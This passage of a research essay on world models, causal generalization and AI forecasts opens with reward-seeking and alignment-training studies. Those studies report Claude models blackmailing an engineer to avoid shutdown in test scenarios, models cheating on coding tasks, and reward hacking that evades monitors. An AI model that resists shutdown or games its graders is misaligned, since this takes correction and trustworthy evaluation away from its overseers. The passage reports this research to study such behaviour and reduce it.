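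| Training situation | Local habit | Intended goal | Grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, sound grading | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| New task, sound grading | Usually not rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Grader prefers a wrong answer | Varies | Not rewarded | Rewarded |

Adding more tasks of the second kind removes local habits, just as placing coins randomly did. But no row rewards the intended goal without also rewarding the pursuit of approval. If the grading is always sound, the two goals never lead to different behavior, and the coverage condition fails. If the grading is sometimes faulty, the reward is wrong in exactly the situations where they do. Minimax-regret training would not solve this, because it would compute regret from the same grader's scores.

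Højmark and colleagues likewise point out that training cannot penalize a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader. A reward-seeker that guesses wrong about what the grader wants will score worse than a model that simply does the task well, but they note that such mistakes usually become rarer with further training.

The model's starting point also gives some reason for hope. If pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the grader's approval earn the same reward, whichever is more common before reinforcement learning may stay more common, which is a reason to work on a model's character early.

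### Training on the test and training on the reasons

In fictional scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did so, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think the model fell back on behaving like an AI in a dramatic story, which it had learned from general text.

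Two results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat training also substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were no help with the users' requests. The absence of tools had been a constant feature of safety training, as the coin's position was in CoinRun training.

The team then compared several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4, using the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

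| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

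The surprising result is in the second row, where the examples all showed the right behaviour in situations very similar to the test but made little difference. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives to the user, since the researchers had turned off its private reasoning.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model could not have learned a rule such as "don't blackmail anyone when you find compromising emails" from it. The improvement in the test scenarios must have come from something more general, which makes it better evidence about new situations than an equal improvement from test-like data. The model trained with the advice data also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in a separate automated alignment assessment, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5,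 whose production training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

When the researchers made the advice data without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, although the data was still unlike the test. The quality of the answers, rather than their distance from the test, may therefore explain much of the difference between datasets.

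The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. The benefit of such training survived later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment on alignment midtraining, by contrast, the effect of the documents mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the different results.

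These results do not establish that Claude acquired the intended goal. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, and a reward-seeker that took the scenarios for graded tests could also behave well in them. The effect of documents about the constitution is especially ambiguous, because they might change what the model cares about, or the model might learn from them what Anthropic is likely to reward. Repeating the experiments with documents that describe a grader rewarding behaviour that conflicts with the constitution would help distinguish these possibilities.

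### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. Cheating on coding tasks is an important case. Højmark and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which training on open cheating increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training data. They suggest that the models had learned to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. *Inoculation prompting*, a partial remedy, changes the training instructions to allow the cheating. Cheating then no longer goes against what the developers asked for, so the model learns less about defying them.

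This seems to conflict with the results on Claude, where 30 million tokens of resisting temptation barely carried over to nearly identical temptations. One possible explanation is that training changes behavior more broadly when the model learns a general description of itself from the data, such as "I am the sort of assistant that cheats", than when it learns a rule that applies almost nowhere else, such as "decline in this kind of scene". That would also explain why examples with ethical reasons worked better than examples without them. This is a guess about what happens inside the network, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

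Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect, so the two kinds of cheating must have shared some mechanisms, at least in those models.

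Good behaviour can generalize in the same way. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness, which improved results on several other alignment tests. They reproduced the main results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suggest this was because their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and because newer models had less room to improve.

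It is still difficult to predict how training a model to change one tendency will affect its others. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. Outside entrants submitted predictions before seeing the data, and the group scored them by rank correlation. The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its blank answers count as predictions of no effect. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. Random guessing would score about 0, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85.

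## Tests of whether trained models learn and need causal structure

To pursue any goal, a system needs to predict what its actions will do. Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently robust agent has the information to do this, but they did not prove that ordinary training supplies it. Researchers have therefore tested whether trained networks hold a usable model of their environment, and also whether building causal structure into a system helps it after a shift. These are separate questions, because a network could learn a good causal model without having causal structure built in.

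### Editing a board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps. The network received only lists of squares, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory cannot explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

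The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal activity. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same method on an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also edited the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the new board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

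These edits are interventions on the network's record of the game, and its predictions changed correctly even in positions very different from any in its training. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler code for the board, in which the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network updates its record of the board, then computes the legal moves from it.

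### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

A program can score well on a test of predicting legal moves without knowing anything about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

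A stricter test used taxi journeys. Networks learned to continue lists of directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks. The test for a consistent map compared two different partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a correct map accepts the same continuations after both.

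They also forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Consistency score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
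| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it almost always failed when one turn in every ten was a detour. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

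The random-walk network was larger than the first network and trained on about 30 times as many routes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of random turns. But the second network trained on ten times as many routes as the first and did no better. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games passed the stricter tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games did neither.

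We would expect this on causal grounds, because drivers on shortest routes choose each turn based on their destination. Data from these routes therefore show only where turns toward a destination lead. A random turn is an intervention on the driver's action, so it shows where a street leads whether or not it is on the way to the destination.

### Orbits without gravity

The same group later asked what a network falls back on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their method an *inductive bias probe*. In Othello, for example, they label each board 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and see how it labels other games. They repeat this many times and compute two scores:

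respecting state = how often two games that reach the same board get the same label

distinguishing state = 1 − how often two games that reach different boards get the same label

A network that generalizes from the board should score well on both. Instead, the networks tended to generalize from the set of legal next moves, and treated different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This is compatible with the editing results. The network uses the board to find legal moves, but may not use it for a different task.

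In the main test, a network learned to predict simulated planetary orbits accurately, including orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law or any other single law, and the formula that best fitted them changed with the sample of solar systems.

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. Both accounts can predict the path of an undisturbed planet. But if something halved the sun's mass midway through an orbit, the old ellipse would give the wrong path, while Newton's law would still give the correct one.

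Part of the failure may come from how the network received its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this poorly. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal map, so the network couldn't measure the distances it needed to find a force that depends on them.

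Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to past positions in training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back the network could look. The network fitted ellipses when it had a long history and developed an internal representation of Newtonian force when it had a very short one. When the time steps are small, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one under Newton's law, so the restriction ruled out the curve-fitting solution. A network trained to predict sequences can thus learn the mechanism, but here that depended on a restriction chosen by people who knew what kind of law to expect.

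### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

World models for robots take an action as an input, so they ought to separate what an action does from when a skilled operator would take it. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eight variants of four simulated tasks that kept the same physics but changed the goals. Every position and action in a variant was individually common in the original training data, but many combinations of position and action were rare.

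In the original task Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In Avoid-T, it only has to move around while keeping away from the block. The researchers trained each world model on expert demonstrations of the original task, then let a planning program use the model to search for actions that would reach a goal. These are the success rates for some of the tasks:

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Predictor given true positions |
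|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 85% | 74% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 41% | 32% | 71% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 27% | 35% | 70% | 74% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 11% | 24% | 17% |

The first three models work from images, while the predictor in the last column received the exact positions of everything relevant. It performed well on Avoid-T, so the other models' failures there must come at least partly from how they encode images. But it did much worse on Stack-T and Extract-Peg, which require precise contact with an object. Its one-step prediction error on Stack-T was 476 times its error on Push-T. The ratio exaggerates the change because the Push-T error was tiny, but the drop in success shows that the larger error mattered.

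The Sensorimotor World Model, however, which is also trained to infer each action from the images before and after it, showed no drop in performance on Avoid-T. DINO-WM improved from 60% to 89% on a variant of a fourth task, which involved moving a cube.

Nam and colleagues explain how a model can come to ignore its action input. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the model can fit the data by predicting the usual outcome:

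prediction(next state | state, action) ≈ Σ P(next state | state, a) × π(a | state), summing over all actions a

Here π(a | state) is how often the expert takes action a in that state. The right-hand side does not depend on the supplied action. To check for this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, fed LeWorldModel a range of alternative actions, and measured how much its internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform, such as on the approach to the block. This kind of shortcut would produce such low sensitivity, although, as they note, low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

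Push-T and Avoid-T have the same physics, but the data do not show what that physics does in the new cases. This is the same obstacle as in the drug trial without old people.

Learning causal structure could reduce the number of cases that are new to a model. When an arm moves through empty space, its next position does not depend on where the block is. A model that has learned this can predict a familiar movement even when the block is in an unfamiliar place. Nam and colleagues prove a result of this kind for mechanisms that depend on only a few variables, provided the model has already identified those mechanisms and training covered all the values of their inputs. The effect of a push is harder to predict because it depends on many variables at once.

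### Random actions and rearranged rooms

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) replaced a share σ of experts' actions with random ones in three simulated tasks where several agents had to coordinate, for example by letting each other pass in a narrow corridor. Ghosh then trained world models on the resulting data and tested them on agents that behaved very differently from the experts. Prediction error fell steadily as σ rose, by up to a factor of 100 in one task.

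Some models also received a causal graph that a discovery algorithm had estimated from the same data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs made better predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same σ, and a model without a graph did equally well on the same data. Random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions, so the better graphs did not cause the better predictions. Causal knowledge may still have been necessary, because a network that correctly predicts the results of unusual actions has learned something causal, even if nobody gave it a graph.

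The graph did help in one setting where the model could observe only part of the environment, cutting error by about half. A deliberately corrupted graph gave worse results than no graph.

Random actions also had a limit, in that their benefit was largely confined to the original room layout. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms without retraining the models, error rose to 1.9 times its level in the original layout for models trained with the least randomness, and to 5.3 times for those trained with the most. These ratios do not show that randomness did harm, because a model that was more accurate in the original layout can have a higher ratio and still make smaller errors.

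In another test, Ghosh kept the layout and changed only the rule for how agents move, and error stayed about the same. Ghosh takes this as evidence that unfamiliar positions, not faulty dynamics, caused the earlier errors. But an unmodified model could not have known the new rule, so the change presumably affected few of the predictions.

### Testing causal reasoning in language models

Language models are harder to test in this way because people have written down so many causal facts. A model that correctly answers a question about smoking and cancer may be repeating its training text, so a test needs to use a causal system that no text describes.

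Vafa's team tried one such test in 2024, using seating puzzles. Two different lists of clues can leave exactly the same seating plans possible, and a consistent solver should then accept the same further clues after either list. The models of the time often solved complete puzzles but failed this check. Newer models have replaced them all, so the scores are of little use now, but the design is still useful because it tests whether a model has a consistent picture of the situation separately from whether it answers correctly.

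It does not test whether a model can choose an informative experiment. The earlier puzzle of X and Y would test this if the variables had invented names, because experiments can settle it but more observations cannot. A model that kept asking for observations would fail, even if it explained the difference between correlation and causation fluently. Larger versions, with many variables and a limited number of experiments, would let researchers compare the model's choices with random ones and with the best possible strategy.

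### Causal features on real data

Ordinary prediction is the easiest setting in which to test whether causal structure improves performance after a shift. The usual argument is that causes are stable while other correlations change, so a predictor that uses only causes should work better in new places and populations. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

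For each task, the study used published research to sort the available features by their causal relationship to the outcome. When predicting diabetes, for example, it counted education and past smoking as causes. It put obesity and diet in a wider "arguably causal" group, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. It excluded high blood pressure from both groups because it can be an effect of diabetes. The study then trained about 42,000 models with various learning methods and tested them on groups left out of the training data.

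In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both the original population and the new one. Their accuracy also did not drop more sharply in the new population than that of the other models. In seven tasks, models limited to the clearest causes did little more than predict the most common answer every time. In the five tasks with known effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

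Misclassified features probably don't explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed and added single features, and tested 500 random subsets per task. Only one task produced exceptions, where the subsets that did better left out a feature that was almost certainly a cause.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) interprets Nastl and Hardt's study differently. It finds that the relation between several of the "causal" features and the outcome changed between populations, while some non-causal features were stable. On this reading, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these data, not that stable causes are useless. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they say they are challenging how realistic the assumptions are. In their example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A selection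 diagram of this example would have an S node pointing to the outcome.

### Invariant risk minimization

Sorting features by hand is impossible for images, where the inputs are millions of pixels. *Invariant risk minimization*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find stable features automatically by comparing several training environments. It learns a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w that works from Φ, and minimizes the total error under one constraint:

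for every training environment e, w has the lowest error in e of all predictors that work from Φ

In the coloured-digit example, the best prediction from colour has 90% confidence in one source and 80% in the other, so no single predictor based on colour is best in both. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both, so a representation of shape alone satisfies the constraint. If colour had been 90% reliable in both sources, the constraint would not have ruled it out.

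Results on realistic data are mixed at best. Nastl and Hardt had enough training environments to use invariant risk minimization in eight tasks. In those tasks, neither it nor four related methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. They also cite a large 2020 comparison on images, in which no such method consistently beat ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports much the same for most methods on the WILDS benchmark, although its own causally motivated method improved on ordinary training in almost every dataset.

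The benchmarks may be part of the problem. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen (2024) argues that a dataset can reveal the value of causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. In many datasets, the models that do best in training also do best elsewhere, which suggests that the correlations have not changed in this way.

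### Which model adapts faster

Causal structure might still help a system recover after a shift. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that a model with the correct causal direction adapts fastest because it has fewer mechanisms to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) found that this advantage depends on what changed.

Suppose X causes Y and each has K possible values. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), and the reverse model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both fit the original data perfectly. After an intervention, training updates each model's parameters slightly after each new case. The number of cases needed to adapt a model depends mainly on the squared distance between its old parameters and the new correct ones.

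If the intervention changes the distribution of X, the causal model has to update only P(X), whereas the reverse model has to update everything. With K = 20, that is 20 parameters compared with 420. Le Priol and colleagues prove that:

distance for the reverse model ≥ K × distance for the causal model

If the intervention sets Y independently of X, the causal model has to replace its whole table of P(Y | X), and the reverse model can be closer to its target. In simulations with one common way of generating the probabilities, the reverse model adapted faster in this case, but the causal model was faster on average over both kinds of intervention. With another way of generating the probabilities, the causal model's advantage was slight after a change to X and absent after a change to Y.

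### Mild shifts and worst cases

These results are compatible with the proof that robust agents need a causal model, because the two concern different demands. Suppose a doctor's rule for predicting a disease from its causes is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. A symptom agrees with the disease 90% of the time in training, but its reliability can change. The last column is for a system that knows how reliable the symptom is and picks the best of three rules: follow the causes, follow the symptom, or predict the opposite of the symptom.

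| How often the symptom agrees | Error using the symptom | Error using the causes | Error if told the reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 85% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 10% |

Someone who must choose one fixed rule and wants to guard against the worst case should use the causes. Nastl and Hardt cite a theorem that supports this when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. But most real populations differ in ways more like those in the first two rows, where the symptom is the better predictor. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. In the extreme case, two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the best prediction for each kind is the same in both.

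The table also shows that having a causal model is different from using only causal features. Richens and Everitt's agent is told what has changed, so it corresponds to the last column. It uses the symptom whenever the symptom is informative, and it needs a causal model to determine when that is the case. Nastl and Hardt's experiments do not test this ability, because their predictors received no information about the shift.

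The theorem has been proved, so experiments can't refute it, but they could show that it has little to do with real systems, whose users care about only a small part of the set of shifts it covers. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. If so, systems that cope with more kinds of change should also behave in ways that imply more accurate models. Evidence that this relationship fails would count against the theorem's relevance, especially if a system stayed reliable under every change its users were likely to meet while its behaviour implied a badly wrong causal model. The theorem implies that such a system would fail under some other shift, but perhaps only one that nobody would ever encounter.

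The taxi networks provide a little evidence on each side. The one with the most consistent map was by far the best at handling detours, as Richens and Everitt would expect. But that network completed every route when 10% of its turns were detours, even though its map included impossible streets. Detours change the route but not the streets, so a harder test would be to close some streets, tell the network which ones, and see whether it could still find a route.

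## What the theorems imply for forecasts of AI capability

Most tests of AI systems set new tasks in the same environment instead of changing it, for example by closing streets in Manhattan. Forecasts of AI capability rest largely on the results of these tests. *General agents contain world models* addresses this situation. It proves that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its policy how the environment responds to its actions.

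The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current one, and that it can get from any state to any other. A given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed *transition probability*. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its *depth* n is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot attempts the repair only if that is more likely to succeed, so its choice gives information about the odds of success.

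An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 would achieve it at least 72% of the time.

### Either-or questions

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. An observer asks a robot to raise one arm and then press the button ten times. If the robot raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can influence the door only through the button, so the best it can do is pick the likelier outcome. The observer only needs to see which arm it raises to know which outcome it picked.

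If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to six and its left arm from seven upwards. From this switch, an observer can infer that the median number of openings is seven out of ten, so P is about 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose an option that is only half as likely as the other. This means it can switch at six, seven or eight, so the observer learns only that P is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8.

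The observer repeats this for every state, action and result. The agent needs to be competent only at the small set of goals that the procedure uses, not at every goal of the same depth. In Richens and Everitt's proof, the observer also looked for a switching point, but by changing the odds in the environment, whereas here only the goals change.

### How accurate the model has to be

If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

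|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

When the true value is 0.5, no estimate between 0 and 1 can be off by more than 0.5, so the first row contains no information. A goal with ten button presses has depth 21, and a goal of depth 2 is too short for even one press. At depth 101, which allows 50 presses, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must have a fairly accurate model. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must also have one if its goals are about ten times as long. Performance on long tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of a world model than performance on short ones, even when the agent usually fails at the long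 tasks.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition, so good performance on ordinary long tasks does not let a forecaster infer that a system understands rare accidents.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model, in the sense of knowing transition probabilities. The paper proves this with an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whether the chance of a given result is 0.1 or 0.9, so the agent's choices give no information about that chance. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorems, which concern agents that make a single decision, because those agents have to decide well under a huge range of shifts. The shifts provide the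 comparisons that longer-term goals provide here.

### Extracting the model from a simulated agent

The paper tests a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. These are the average errors in the transition probabilities that the procedure recovered:

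| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents did not know the odds themselves.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The procedure still recovered accurate world models from agents that did well on average. If this held in larger environments, average scores would be better evidence of a world model than the theorem alone suggests.

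But each agent had already built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The procedure recovered this model from the agent's choices alone, which was a real achievement, but the experiment could not show that an agent without an explicit model acquires an implicit one.

### New tasks and changed environments

Handling changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new tasks. Suppose pulling a lever sets two lights, X and Y, to the same state 90% of the time. A robot that knows how often each combination results can choose the best action for any goal that involves the lights, without knowing whether X controls Y or Y controls X. If someone then tapes X's switch in the "on" position, the robot needs to know which light controls the other to predict Y.

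The robot has some causal knowledge, since it knows what its own actions do, but it does not know how two variables that change at the same moment are causally related. *General agents contain world models* suggests that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge, much as observations and interventions belong to different layers of Pearl's hierarchy.

A system that passes a thousand new tests in a familiar environment may still be fragile when the environment changes. Counting the tasks a system can do measures its breadth, so forecasting its robustness requires separate evidence.

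### A ceiling on general competence

The paper argues from its theorem that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Such a model is hard to learn because the world is open-ended and complex, hidden factors confound the data, and data are limited. Nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks in an environment that can't be modeled well enough in advance. The agent will have to learn some of what it needs by trying things, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds. For example, if a treatment takes five years to show its effects, a faster computer does not shorten the wait.

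This inference is sound, but "at least as hard as learning a world model" is a definite bound only if we know how hard learning a world model is. In an environment with 30 two-valued variables, a table of an action's effects in each state would need over a billion rows. If each variable's next value depends on only three of the current values, 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities describe the action completely. The theorem applies equally to both cases, though the difficulty differs by a factor of millions.

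Odds that are hard to learn limit an agent's capability, but chance alone does not, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin, but an agent that knows the coin is fair bets on it as well as anyone could.

The paper states that the limit holds for any agent, natural or artificial, and human doctors and engineers also work with incomplete models. The theorem therefore does not imply that AI capability is capped below human level. That conclusion would also require a reason to think AI systems will learn worse models than people do.

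### Spillover from one task to others

The same theorem also suggests that training on a few tasks could in principle give a system all the knowledge it needs for every other task in the same environment. The proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, and an accurate world model contains enough information to find a good policy for any well-defined goal in that environment. The paper offers this as an explanation of *emergent capabilities*, abilities that a system acquires without specific training. Richens and Everitt had made a similar suggestion, which they called speculative, about causal models.

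Like Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3, the result shows only what is possible in principle, because it ignores the computation needed to find a plan. The rules of chess are a complete and exact model of the game, and a person can learn them in an afternoon, but most people still can't find the best move.

Small errors in an agent's estimates also compound over long tasks. If each step of a 100-step plan succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 37% of the time. An agent that believes each step succeeds 97% of the time will expect the plan to succeed only 5% of the time. It will prefer an alternative that works 10% of the time, and lose almost three quarters of its chance of success. The same error would hardly matter for a task with two or three steps. Knowledge that a system picks up from short tasks may therefore be too imprecise for long ones.

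Ordinary training tasks may not resemble the goals in the proof, which make the agent repeat one action many times and bet on how often a given outcome follows. The robot world models that learned to push a block often failed to stack one under the same physics, which shows that learning can transfer only partly between tasks. The theorem also assumes one environment with a fixed set of states. It gives no reason to expect that a system trained to write software will become good at running a hospital, unless that training also teaches it how hospitals respond to decisions.

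The two forecasts are compatible, because a system could have a good model of some domains, where its abilities would spread quickly from task to task, and a poor model of others, where they would not.

### Whether passive data is a barrier

One possible reason for expecting AI systems to learn worse models than people is that developers train them largely on recorded data. The argument goes as follows:

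1. Observations alone do not generally determine what an intervention would do.
2. An agent that stays competent under all the shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorems must have learned a causal model.
3. AI systems learn from observations alone.
4. Therefore, AI systems cannot stay competent under all those shifts.

The first two steps have proofs, but the third confuses two senses of "passive". A system that reads text does not choose what it reads, but the text can describe the results of interventions. In the original puzzle about X and Y, one sentence reporting that someone set X to 1 in 200 cases, and that Y was 1 in about 180 of them, would be enough to establish that X causes Y. Written records describe an enormous number of experiments, from clinical trials to people changing a line of code and seeing what broke.

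Reading about experiments is not as good as running them. If a hundred teams test a useless drug and only the five that happen to see a benefit publish their results, a reader will find five successes and no failures. A system may also have to judge whether a result from one setting carries over to another, which is the problem selection diagrams address. But a human scientist who reads the same journals faces these difficulties too.

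The third step is also wrong because current systems do more than read. In reinforcement learning they act and observe the results, and in use they can run programs, search for information and try again. A system that can experiment after training can finish training without a complete causal model, as long as it has a good procedure for finding out what it doesn't know.

In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues examined whether a system could learn passively how to discover causes by experiment. They trained agents to imitate experts who first tested which variables had an effect and then used what they had found. The agents could then apply this strategy to causal links that had never occurred in their training data, as long as they could intervene for themselves at test time. Language models could do something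 similar after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations.

More recent systems are much better at this. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model of that name, reports a score of 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation adds that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The result shows that leading systems are no longer limited to observing X and Y, though it does not show what passive data alone can achieve, because the model's training included reinforcement learning.

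The fourth step would go too far even for a system that learned from observations alone. The first two steps imply only that no training method can *guarantee* competence in every environment that fits the data. Richens and Everitt note that the inductive biases of deep learning may be enough for low regret in many real settings. In the earlier case where someone flips X, suppose a system's biases lead it to the right causal direction in nine environments out of ten. Its regret is 0.8 when it gets the direction wrong, so its regret averages 0.08, compared with 0.4 for a system that hedges by tossing a coin. Most users would prefer the first system, even though the hedging system has the better guarantee.

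The argument still holds where nobody has run the relevant experiment, the system cannot run it, and no reliable assumption can replace it. Such cases are far fewer than all those outside the training data, but they may include the effects over 20 years of an economic policy that no country has tried.

### Forecasts that expected too little

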